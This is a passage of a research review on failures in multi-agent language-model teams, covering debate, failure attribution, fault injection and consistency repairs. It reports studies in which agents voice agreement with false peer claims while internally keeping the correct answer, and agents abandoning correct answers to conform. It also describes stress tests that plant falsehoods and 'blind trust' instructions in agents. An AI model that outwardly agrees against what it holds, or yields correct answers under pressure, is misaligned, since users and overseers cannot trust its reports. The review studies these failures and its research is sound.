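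Al-Masri concludes that models agree on which services are relevant but strongly disagree on which to use first, but the main evidence doesn't show extra disagreement at the top of the list. Average overlap was 0.50 on an ordinary measure and 0.33 on one that gives more weight to the top, and the two numbers are on different scales. Under the published formula for the second measure, two identical lists of ten score only 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. As a share of that maximum, 0.33 is about 0.51, which is close to the ordinary measure's 0.50.

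Each model produced one list per job, so the study cannot separate differences between models from differences between runs of the same model. A different ranking also does not imply a different reading of the job, since two weather services may be equally good. The choice between them matters only if the agents need to use the same one.

### The same question in different words

An orchestrator that divides a request usually rewords it for each agent, so even identical models receive different context. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) tested how much the wording matters when the correct answer stays the same. They took questions from two mathematics benchmarks and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. They reworded the questions by paraphrasing them or replacing a few words with synonyms, and changed the presentation by reordering sentences, altering the layout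 or adding an irrelevant sentence. They counted how often an agent's answer differed from its own answer to the original question.

gap = rate of changed answers after rewording − rate after changes of presentation

For example, an agent that changes 30% of its answers after rewording and 10% after changes of presentation has a gap of 20 points. The average gap was 19.7 points, and the gap was positive in 64 of 68 test configurations, which combined ten models with different benchmarks and prompting methods. Zhang and Guo compared edits of similar size, so the gap isn't simply due to paraphrases changing more of the text. Random variation between runs is also an unlikely explanation, because it should affect both rates about equally.

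The size of the gap is much less certain. Most of the models were small, and without the Qwen models the gap was 11.1 points. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the paraphrases, and a 7-billion-parameter one checked that the answer stayed the same. If the checker approved paraphrases that changed the question, the agents were right to change their answers. When another model rechecked a sample of the checker's decisions, the two agreed only moderately (kappa 0.50), and the gap was positive in just 20 of 36 configurations.

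Zhang and Guo also kept one model, Qwen2.5-14B, out of the main analysis and used it to test their conclusions. The gap in its answers was only about one point. They compared its reasoning step by step and found that rewording usually left the first action unchanged, but from the second step moved the reasoning further from the original than changes of presentation did. Similarity to the original was 5.6 points lower at the second step and about 9 points lower at the third and fourth. Checking only the first action would have missed this extra drift, though it seldom affected the result, given the small gap in the answers.

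Suppose the retailer's orchestrator splits a request for daily net sales by asking one agent to "total the sales for each calendar day" and another to "sum the refunds by transaction date". The split is reasonable, but the second wording could lead the agent to use the refund table's date column, which is in UTC. Both agents might begin by opening a table, so their first actions would not reveal that they define a day differently.

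Hayler and colleagues found that wording also affected how models played the cat and dog game, although the rules and points stayed the same. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the light was described as red or blue instead of on or off, and translating the game into German changed several models' choices.

A signal in these games can reasonably be read in two ways, but each question in Zhang and Guo's study has only one correct answer. If an agent gives two different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong. The gap Zhang and Guo measure therefore reflects unreliable reasoning as well as changes in how the agent interprets the question, and it would be zero for an agent that always answered correctly.

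### Agreement on the wrong reading

Making an agent more consistent does not necessarily make it more successful. Abichandani and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to reduce the divergence between its runs, and on ToolSandbox divergence fell by more than half, from 0.672 to 0.317. Average progress on the tasks barely changed, from 0.557 to 0.562, and the share of tasks completed on a single attempt fell from 29.7% to 25.0%. With only eight test tasks, that fall may be chance, but there is no sign that reducing divergence prevented many failures. On one τ²-bench task, training made the agent's results vary less but lowered its average progress from 0.375 to 0.125.

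Teams can also agree too early. In the Hidden Profile task, Chen and colleagues gave some agents extra instructions based on theories of collaboration, including Clark and Brennan's work on common ground. With messages limited to 15 words, all the GPT-5.5 agents chose the right candidate under ordinary instructions, and none did with the extra ones. The reported percentages fit a single run of three votes per condition, so the difference could be chance. But in the logs, agents sometimes took the extra instructions as a cue to be polite and settled on a candidate before pooling their facts, which may explain the result.

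Using copies of one model therefore has a drawback even when the copies agree. If both of the retailer's agents assume UTC, comparing their readings won't reveal the problem. An agent on a different model might assume New York dates and expose it, much as a debate between agents on different models can bring out an error that identical agents share.

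## Whether failure comes from mistakes or from disagreement left unsettled

If failed teams start with more mistakes than successful ones, that suggests the individual models are the problem, but if both start with the same number of mistakes and only the successful teams correct them, that suggests failure comes from how the agents interact.

### Errors in failed and successful debates

Pitre and colleagues ran debates on 7,300 tasks from eight question sets, covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require several facts. The teams usually had three, five or seven agents, running on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. In most debates outside programming, the agents first answered independently, then saw the others' answers and reasons, and could revise their own for up to five rounds. If they never agreed, a moderator chose the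 answer. Of the 3,543 runs that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 had lasted more than one round, and Pitre and colleagues based the taxonomy on those.

GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, summarised each failed trace and proposed labels for its errors, which the researchers merged and sorted into six broad categories. They checked this taxonomy on 200 failed traces, each read by three people. Before seeing the taxonomy, the annotators described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of these errors fitted one of its specific labels. When the annotators then applied the labels, the sets chosen by two annotators overlapped by 0.73 on average, where 1 means identical. The automatic labels matched the final human ones fairly closely, with an F1 score of 0.84. Because the check used only failed debates, it does not show how well the labels work on successful ones.

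The researchers then compared their 500 labelled successes with 2,277 failed debates from the same six question sets.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or understanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus (a type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |
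| Persistent wrong framing (a type of recovery error) | 8% | 60% |

Premature consensus means that agents settle on an answer without checking it independently. Pitre and colleagues conclude that what matters is whether agents recover from mistakes, not whether they make them. At first sight, this strongly supports the view that failure arises from the interaction between agents.

### The label closest to a misread task

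Persistent wrong framing shows the largest relative difference. The label applies when agents keep a flawed interpretation or line of reasoning after someone offers a correction or an alternative. In the retailer's report, it would apply if one agent suggested New York dates and the team kept using UTC.

That would be a shared misreading, because a team that keeps one wrong framing to the end is mostly in agreement. The label also covers much that is unrelated to how agents read the task. For example, in 222 of the 1,993 traces with this label, agents made a superficial fix to an error without checking whether it worked.

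The taxonomy's label for agents working from different interpretations of the task appears in only 98 of the 3,211 failed traces (3%). A separate label for misunderstanding the question, which requires only one agent to be confused, appears in 351 (11%). Different interpretations were also among the easier errors to recover from. This makes sense in a debate, where agents that read a question differently will often give different answers and can see that they disagree.

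### A contrast that is partly built in

The taxonomy defines a recovery error as a group's failure to find, repair or keep the better-supported answer, so a wrong final answer nearly implies one. If agents ignored each other and repeated their first answers in every round, any debate in which they disagreed would show a recovery error when the final answer was wrong but not when it was right, even though discussion had no effect in either case.

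Hiding the outcome from the annotator model only partly helps, because a model that can work out the answer can tell whether the team got it right. The outcome was also hidden only for the 500 successful debates. For the failed debates, the prompt asked the model to explain why the debate had failed.

The two prompts also seem to have had different thresholds for what counts as an error. Communication errors appeared in 34.6% of successful debates and only 18.4% of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues attribute this to minor issues that only the outcome-blind prompt picked up, so they interpret only large gaps. But the different thresholds could hide a gap in reasoning errors. If the outcome-blind prompt also picked up minor reasoning errors, equal rates of 35% would mean the failed teams made more of the serious ones.

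A smaller data set in the same study avoids several of these problems. It has 152 pairs of debates, each with one success and one failure on the same question. The annotating model did not know the outcomes, so the researchers had to rewrite the definition of one recovery label that referred to the correct answer. Premature consensus appeared in 134 of the 304 debates, "split nearly evenly between correct and incorrect debates". If this phrase describes the 134 cases, premature consensus was about as common in successes as in failures on the same questions. But it could also describe the whole sample, which the researchers had deliberately balanced, and they give no separate counts. The total is consistent with either reading, since the original rates of 20% and 71% would predict about 138 cases.

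### Who was wrong at the start

The agents' first answers provide a more direct test because they do not depend on anyone's labels. Pitre and colleagues compared the majority's first answer with the team's final answer and reported the results as shares of all debates.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| First majority wrong | 20.7% | 40.6% |

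The first majority answer was wrong in 92% of the failed debates but only 37% of the successful ones, so failed teams did start with more mistakes, even if the labels for reasoning errors suggest otherwise. Only 9% of correct first majorities ended up wrong after discussion.

An interaction failure is easiest to see when an agent has the right answer and the team still gets it wrong. In 13.5% of the debates, a minority began with the right answer but the team ended with a wrong one. In another 3.6%, the team lost a correct majority. Together these cases make up at most 17.1% of all debates, while 44.2% of debates failed. If these figures capture every such case, no agent started with the right answer in at least 61% of failures. Better discussion might still have led some of those teams to the right answer, but individual limits, missing facts or a shared misreading are more natural explanations.

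### The same team before and after talking

Comparing a team's vote before and after a debate holds the initial mistakes fixed. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, made this comparison with teams of three agents running on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. Each team answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, five times. The agents voted on their independent answers, revised them over two rounds of debate, and voted again. The table shows some of the ten teams.

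| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

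Accuracy fell after debate in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and benchmark. Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and a correct agent was most likely to give up its answer when no other agent agreed with it. This is good evidence that discussion can cause failures. But even in the worst case, the team was wrong on 60% of the questions before the debate and 72% after it, so the net loss from debate was about a sixth of its final failures. Debate also corrected some answers, so it turned more answers from right to wrong than the net loss shows.

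Agents that give up correct answers are unlikely to do so mainly because they think their task is to reach agreement. Wynn and colleagues tested a similar explanation by telling agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers and should maximise it. Correct agents still gave up their answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The stronger models generally lost less, which suggests that holding on to a correct answer depends partly on ability.

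*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion. In its model of debate, an agent's belief in the right answer may rise or fall in response to what its peers say, but on average it stays the same from round to round. Nearly all the benefit of a team comes from voting. The falls in accuracy that Wynn and colleagues measured show that real teams can do worse than the model predicts.

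*The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) used uncontroversial moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. When several agents discussed these cases, they reached the wrong judgement in 19.2% of them. The paper attributes this to facts that were lost during the discussion. The single model might also have got some of these cases wrong if it had judged them again.

### Agreement without persuasion

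Agreement among agents does not show that they persuaded each other. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether programs were correct, first independently and then in three rounds of debate. On the 291 programs with usable verdicts throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round, while accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the debate, the panel was wrong on 24 programs, but its vote was split on 16 of them, which gave some warning of error. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22 programs, and its vote was unanimous on all of them.

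Shu then asked the judges to look again without showing them anyone else's verdict. This alone produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity, so most of the rise would have happened without a debate. An annotator who saw the judges converge after reading each other's views would probably call the convergence premature consensus and blame the interaction.

The judges still followed their peers. When Shu showed them random verdicts that happened to contain a majority, 89.5% of the judges that changed their verdicts moved towards it. The results also mainly cover easy programs, because the study dropped any program on which a judge's reply was unreadable, and the judges had disagreed more about the dropped programs.

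Agents can also agree in words while keeping a different premise internally. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) asked models to complete statements, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. Three scripted peers then all insisted on a wrong answer, such as Rome. Depending on the model, agents gave in between 8% and 90% of the time. The study also translated each model's internal state into the words it was inclined to produce. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still clearly represented the original country, Spain, although nobody had mentioned it. This was true of all four models when the agent's own earlier answer was hidden. The agents may not have believed what they represented, but a reader of the transcript would see only agreement.

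However, teams that agree quickly are often right. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran, teams that agreed after the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for teams that needed more rounds, presumably because easy questions led to quick agreement. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), accuracy ranged from 67.9% to 94.9% when debates stopped early because all the agents agreed.

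### How correct minorities lose

Larger teams are more likely to include an agent with the right answer, but that agent is also more likely to be outnumbered. Pitre and colleagues found that a correct minority lost in 11.4% of debates among three agents and 17.7% of debates among seven, and won in 7.9% and 2.5% respectively. When there was a correct minority, it therefore won about 41% of the time in teams of three and 12% in teams of seven.

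Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied this problem in teams that included newer models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Four agents discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the team got 28% right and the best single model got 29%, but at least one of the four agents was right on 47.5%.

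Pappu and colleagues use the last figure as their benchmark and report that the team fell 41% short of it. That overstates how much usable knowledge the team lost, because some of the right answers were lucky guesses. On a question with four options, at least one of four agents guessing at random would be right 68% of the time. The team scored almost as well as its best member. When the researchers told the team which agent had the most expertise on each question, it scored 36%, well above any single model. So part of the team's difficulty on these questions was identifying which agent to trust.

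The loss was much clearer on an exercise in which agents rank 15 items for survival on the Moon. One agent, the expert, had NASA's explanations of how useful each item was. The teams used older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and their rankings had about 80% more error than the expert's own, whether or not they knew who the expert was. The transcripts show that agents often proposed a middle position. For example, after one agent suggested moving a heater up the list and the expert explained why that was wrong, another proposed moving it up a little less. Teams that compromised more tended to fall further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55), while deferring to the expert was associated with better results.

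All these agents took the task to be ranking the items by their value for survival. They disagreed about the ranking and settled the disagreement badly, which can happen even when agents interpret the task the same way.

The rules of a debate can change how often this happens. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models look for errors in another model's answers. When the rules encouraged consensus, the pair scored close to the average of its two members, and strong agents sometimes dropped correct judgements to agree with weak ones. They then asked the same models to supply evidence their partner had missed and to quote their sources, and used software to check the quotations. This was the only form of debate that on average beat the stronger model working alone. Since the models were the same, the improvement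 must come from the protocol, although the quotation check may explain some of it.

### What lowered the failure rate

Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions but differed in one feature. These comparisons are better evidence about causes than the labels. Giving agents supporting passages cut the failure rate on HotpotQA and MuSiQue from 74.6% to 36.4%. Explicit roles had no detectable effect, and increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Adding a supervisor made answers less likely to switch back and forth but did not reduce failures overall.

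The effect of the passages partly supports the third view, since information mattered far more than the structure of the team. But without the passages, no agent on the team had the facts, and a single agent would have lacked them too, so the result does not show that dividing the context caused the failures. Those who blame the limits of the models can add that a model that knew more would have needed the passages less, and that more than a third of the debates failed even with them.

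The runs with roles come closer to testing divided context, because only some agents could see the passages. On MuSiQue, the average score over four team set-ups was 51% when everyone had the passages and about 41% when roles restricted access. On HotpotQA, the averages were 76% and 72%. These differences are in the direction the third view predicts, but each set-up had only about 100 questions and the agents' instructions also changed.

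The findings on team size, roles and supervision suggest that reorganising a team is not enough to prevent failure. Interaction between agents may still be a cause, because none of these changes makes agents check a disagreement against the evidence. With seven agents, reasoning errors became less common but correct minority views were lost more often, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out.

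Pitre and colleagues also report that failed teams whose agents all used one model had more recovery errors and fewer communication errors than mixed teams. They suggest that identical agents coordinate easily but share blind spots. This is plausible, but the two kinds of team answered different questions, and an appendix gives this as a reason not to compare them. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, the teams answered the same questions, and mixing models had no consistent effect. Adding one Mistral agent to two Llama agents made the debate more harmful on all three benchmarks, while the team with one agent of each kind gained on two of them.

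### Debating an answer and dividing a task

Agents in a debate all see the whole question and propose complete answers to it, so their disagreements are usually visible. The retailer's sales and refund agents each produce a different table, so they have no shared answer to agree on too early. Even if they exchanged results, the sales and refund tables would not look like competing answers.

Disagreement can still go unsettled when agents divide a task. MAST has a label for agents that ignore another's input, and in CooperBench some agents never answered their partner's questions. But the frequency of unsettled disagreement in debates is a poor guide to its frequency when agents work on separate files or features. Pitre and colleagues note that their taxonomy does not fully cover software development agents, long tasks, or work in which agents interact mainly through files and tools. Mismatched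 interpretations appeared in 3% of failed debates, but they could be much more common in divided tasks, where agents have fewer chances to notice that they understand the assignment differently.

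## Whether failures can be traced to divergent readings and repaired by aligning them

Researchers can investigate whether a labeled problem, such as "mismatched interpretation", causes failures by tracing a failure back to the step that produced it, injecting a fault into a working system, or repairing a suspected fault and rerunning the task.

### Blaming one agent and one step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can trace failures to the agent and step responsible. It covers 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, on questions that required tools such as web browsers. Three experts divided the logs among themselves and identified, for each one, the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason.

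The experts were looking for the decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An agent's mistake is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

Everything before the mistake stays as it was, and the later actions change to fit the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

This is the right kind of question because it concerns what would have happened otherwise. But the experts answered it by reading logs rather than rerunning the systems, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The definition also assumes that once a mistake is fixed, all later actions are correct, so taken literally, fixing any early mistake would make the run succeed.

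Models did poorly at identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when it read the log one step at a time. Random choice would have scored about 21% and 12%. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, the leading reasoning models of early 2025, were not consistently better. But when the answers were added up over many logs, every method correctly identified the agent that made the most decisive errors in one hand-built system. Estimating what share of failures has a certain cause may therefore require less accuracy on each run than debugging a single run does.

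Results from a later benchmark, MP-Bench, cast doubt on whether each failure has one right answer about its cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently judge every step in 289 logs, with no limit on how many each could flag. Of the steps flagged by at least one expert, all three flagged only 16.2%, exactly two flagged 27.8%, and just one flagged 56.1%.

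Much of this disagreement may be reasonable. In the paper's example, one expert blames a step because the team should have searched the web first, while another thinks starting with code was fine. But experts can also miss errors, especially in the hand-built system's logs, which averaged 33 steps. The percentages alone do not show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause, though the experts' written reasons could help.

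MP-Bench scores models on how well their ranking of the steps matches the number of experts who flagged each step, with 1 being a perfect ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on automatically built teams, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The paper concludes that models looked bad on Who&When because of how that benchmark graded them. This may be right, but the models, the logs and the number of attempts also changed. Grading the same answers both ways would be a better test.

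### When neither agent made the mistake

Blaming one agent works badly for the retailer's sales report. Suppose the retailer would accept either time zone as long as sales and refunds match. Moving the refund agent to New York dates fixes the report, and so does moving the sales agent to UTC. Both corrections pass the test for a decisive error, so the rule blames whichever agent acted first, although the order made no difference. (The formal definition also assumes that agents take turns, so it does not cover agents that work in parallel.)

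A decisive error must also be a mistake, but each agent's query was sensible given how it read the task, so neither query qualifies. The mistake could instead be attributed to the orchestrator's vague brief. That would help anyone fixing the system, but the label "orchestrator, step 1" doesn't show that the agents read the task differently. The same label would apply if the orchestrator had told both agents to use the wrong time zone, even though they would then have read the task identically.

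MP-Bench could record both queries because it allows several answers, but it would list them as separate faults. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *AgentAsk* by labelling the messages between agents. They attributed 27.3% of the errors in 824 logs to referential drift, in which agents use the same name or record key for different things. The largest group, at 36.8%, was signal corruption, in which one agent passes on a wrong result and others treat it as true. Data gaps made up 29.1% and capability gaps 6.8%.

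The figure for referential drift is much higher than the 3% of failed debates in which Pitre and colleagues found different interpretations of the task, but the two are not comparable because the first is a share of handoff errors and the second is a share of failed runs. Agents that divide a task may well diverge more often than agents that debate an answer. Labelling handoffs can also miss divergent interpretations. The retailer's agents never message each other, and each gives the orchestrator a table that looks fine by itself, so the problem appears only when someone compares the two tables.

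### Putting the fault there on purpose

Researchers who put a fault into a working system know what they changed, so they don't have to infer the cause from a log. They also don't have to wait for faults that, as *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) points out, may be rare or depend on timing. *Aegis* applies this method to tracing failures, using a language model to insert errors into successful runs. This produced 9,533 traces in which the faulty agents are known. Labels that identify a faulty agent would still poorly describe a failure in which two agents read the task differently and neither is at fault.

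In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 15 kinds of fault. They injected the first four in the table by editing prompts, the next eight by altering what agents wrote or remembered, and the last three by rerouting messages.

| Fault | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | Merged conflicting roles, such as developer and tester, in one agent's instructions |
| Blind trust | Told an agent to accept another agent's input as absolute truth |
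| Conflicting instructions | Added incompatible requirements to the user's request |
| Ambiguous instructions | Replaced specific terms in the request with vague ones |
| Inexecutable plan | Added circular steps or tools that do not exist |
| Critical information loss | Removed constraints or other details from a plan |
| Hallucination | Replaced facts with plausible falsehoods |
| Wrong tool | Swapped the chosen tool for a similar one |
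| Wrong parameters | Altered the values in a tool request |
| Wrong format | Broke the syntax of a tool request |
| Memory loss | Deleted earlier messages |
| Context length violation | Compressed an agent's context too far |
| Message cycle | Sent messages back to their sender |
| Message storm | Sent the same message many times |
| Broadcast amplification | Sent messages to agents that had no use for them |

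They tried these faults on three systems, each running on GPT-5 or on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote short programs in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answered questions about tables, with a judge agent that could send an answer back for correction. Camel paired two agents that shopped on a simulated website. The robustness score is the share of tasks a system could still solve:

robustness = tasks solved with the fault ÷ tasks solved without it

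The ranges below cover both models.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Role ambiguity | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Blind trust | 0% | 6–71% |
| Conflicting or ambiguous instructions | 14% or less | 17–41% |
| Inexecutable plan | 44–56% | over 89% |

Camel kept 61% to 70% of its successes under role ambiguity and none under blind trust. Rerouted messages did little harm in MetaGPT, the only system where the researchers could test them. It kept more than 93% of its successes because its software filters out duplicate and irrelevant messages.

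Unclear instructions were among the most damaging faults, but this does not show that the agents read them differently. In one example, "Sort by revenue descending" becomes "Organize the data appropriately". The new wording omits the correct order, so a single agent would probably fail too. To test for divergence, researchers could give two agents clear but incompatible versions of a request, such as dates in New York time for one and UTC for the other, and compare that team with one whose agents all received the same wrong version.

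Some of the instructions that Jia and colleagues call conflicting may not conflict. One asks for 10% off orders over $100 and a discount of no more than $5. They treat this as impossible to satisfy, but a shop manager might read it as a 10% discount capped at $5.

The comparison between systems is also uncertain. Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's loop of checking and correction for its better recovery, but the systems were doing different tasks, which could also explain the difference. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the general point that a system's structure affects how well it copes with errors. Across four kinds of task, faulty agents lowered performance by 5.5% in hierarchical teams and by 10.5% and 23.7% in teams with two other structures.

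GPT-5, the stronger model, recovered better than DeepSeek-V3 when it could check a claim against the original task. In MetaGPT, GPT-5 kept 45% of its successes when the researchers planted falsehoods, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3. With faulty plans, GPT-5 kept 56% and DeepSeek-V3 kept 44%.

The models' order reversed when researchers told the judge in Table-Critic to trust the answers it was supposed to check, then corrupted the reasoning behind those answers. GPT-5 kept 6% of its successes and DeepSeek-V3 kept 71%, because GPT-5 followed the instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway. GPT-5 had not misread its role specification, so the fault lay in the instructions. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a better model always makes a team more robust.

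### What a repair has to beat

Injecting a fault can show that the fault is harmful, but not how many ordinary failures it causes. Repairing failed runs comes closer to measuring that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers take 100 failed runs, give every agent the intended reading of the task, and run them again. This time 30 succeed. They also rerun the same 100 tasks with nothing changed, and 10 succeed by luck. Alignment can then take credit for about 20 of the 100 failures:

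(30 − 10) ÷ 100 = 20%

This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31% if we treat the two sets of reruns as independent samples.

It is probably also too high, because a repair usually changes more than the agents' readings. Agents that discuss what "each day" means produce extra tokens, and the extra computation alone can raise scores. They also recheck their work and may catch an arithmetic mistake unrelated to dates. A fairer comparison would give the unaligned agents the same number of extra tokens and ask each one to recheck its work without learning how the others read the task. If 16 runs succeeded under those conditions, the number of successes credited to alignment would fall from 20 to 14.

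Telling the agents the intended reading gives them information as well as aligning them, so it would also rescue runs in which they all shared the same misreading. To exclude those runs, researchers need to record each agent's reading before the repair. If 4 of the 14 rescued runs had involved a shared misreading, 10 would remain, half the original estimate.

Clarifying roles in ChatDev, giving the merging agent a full specification, and adding four rules for split puzzles all raised scores. None of these experiments separated the effect of better-aligned readings from the effect of extra information or extra checking.

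### Asking before acting

Jia and colleagues saw agents respond to ambiguous instructions in four ways: they noticed the vagueness and guessed, noticed it and asked the user, noticed it but had no way to ask, or did not notice it. Giving an agent a tool for questioning the user could lead it to ask instead of acting on its own assumptions.

This list gives no rate for each behaviour, so it doesn't show how often agents ask questions. Jia and colleagues also report that the agents' reasoning responded to the ambiguity in every run, which is hard to reconcile with a category for agents that failed to notice it. If the agents did notice it every time, MetaGPT's robustness of 14% or less suggests that noticing ambiguity helps little when nobody can answer their questions.

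Asking is not always the best choice, even when an agent knows what is missing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents and is only sometimes available. While waiting for an answer, an agent can search existing records or do work that does not depend on the missing requirement, such as collecting suppliers' prices. The paper's model assumes that the agent knows a requirement is missing, but the retailer's agents do not know this.

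Lin and colleagues give the job of noticing to a separate module, also called AgentAsk. It reads each message that one agent sends to another, decides whether anything needs clarifying, chooses which agent to ask, and writes the question. It first learned from examples produced by a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then taught it when a question was worth asking, with these rewards at each handoff:

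- +1 if it asked and nothing further needed clarifying
- −1 if it asked and the message still needed clarifying
- 0 if it did not ask

It also lost points for asking too often and gained them when the team's final answer was correct.

Across five benchmarks, the module raised accuracy by up to 4.69% while adding less than 10% to cost and delay. The gain is modest, given that Lin and colleagues attribute most failures to the errors the module is meant to catch. Either its questions left many of those errors uncorrected, or the errors often didn't cause the failures. The gain also comes from addressing all four types of error, so only part of it can come from settling what a word or record refers to.

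### A planner and an actor compare what they see

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, tested a repair with more controls. Their systems pair a planner, which sets sub-goals, with an actor, which chooses the moves. In Sokoban the agents push boxes onto targets, and in MiniGrid they carry out instructions in a grid of rooms, doors and keys. Both agents see the same screen. The method has six steps:

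1. The planner describes the screen on a fixed form and sets a sub-goal. For Sokoban, the form asks for the number of boxes, targets and boxes on targets, and for the contents of the four cells around the player.
2. The actor fills in the same form without seeing the planner's answers, and proposes a move.
3. Software compares the two forms. If they match, the game continues.
4. If they differ, the software pauses the game and shows both agents the disputed answers.
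5. The agents look at the screen again, exchange messages, and revise their forms and, if necessary, the sub-goal or the move.
6. The software compares the forms again. The game resumes once they match or the agents have used up their allowance for discussion.

The agents are not told which answer is right. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as the actor, success on MiniGrid rose from 38.6% to 54.4%, which removed about a quarter of the failures. On Sokoban, four pairs of models gained between 3.7 and 11.5 points. On OSWorld, a set of ordinary desktop computer tasks, success rates were at most one point higher than with the better of two standard methods.

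The method's gain on Sokoban does not come just from describing the screen or having another try. In all three model configurations tested, the method did better than sampling new responses or filling in the forms without comparing them. It also did better than Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, when both agents ran on the same model, but not when they ran on different ones.

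Much of the repair seems to come from the agents reconsidering their answers. On Sokoban, the Sol and Terra pair resolved 98.0% of their disagreements under the full method, and still resolved 90.8% when the software did not point out the specific conflicts. They resolved 37.7% when only the actor could revise its answers.

The forms record what is on the screen, not what the task requires, so these results have less to do with divergent readings than they first seem to. If two agents report different numbers of boxes on the same board, at least one has miscounted, which is a capability limit. Two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed at 41.6% of handoffs when given screenshots, but at only 2.5% when given a text description of the board. For two copies of Claude Opus 5, the rate fell from 26.5% to 9.6%. Most of the disagreement between copies therefore came from trouble reading images.

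An agent's role did affect what it reported, though. Li and colleagues sampled each role repeatedly on 300 fixed screens. With Claude Opus 5, the planner and actor disagreed with each other 22.8 percentage points more often than either disagreed with itself, so random sampling cannot explain the whole difference. Two copies of a model can evidently describe the same screen differently because their roles and context differ.

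In the study, 85% of failed runs contained at least one disagreement, while only 8.4% showed poor planning or execution. But most successful runs probably contained a disagreement too. If agents disagree at 41.6% of handoffs, and these disagreements occur independently, 88% of runs with four handoffs will include at least one.

Li and colleagues also gave both agents a correct description of the state. With Sol and Terra, disagreement fell from 61.9% to 7.3% and success rose from 47.2% to 84.1%. This shows how much an accurate view of the board helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. Giving both agents the same false description would help separate that effect from the effect of accuracy.

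A training experiment comes closer to showing how often agents still fail once they agree. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-32B on conversations in which a planner and an actor noticed a disagreement and settled it. The training cut disagreement on Sokoban from 34.7% to 1.4% and raised success from 55.9% to 66.9%, compared with training that left out these corrections and did not filter for consistency. Three-quarters of the failures remained when almost no disagreement was left. The drop in failures cannot all be credited to agreement, because the training also made each agent much better at reading the board by itself. The share of forms that were completely correct before any discussion rose by 36.5 to 48.0 points across the three model configurations.
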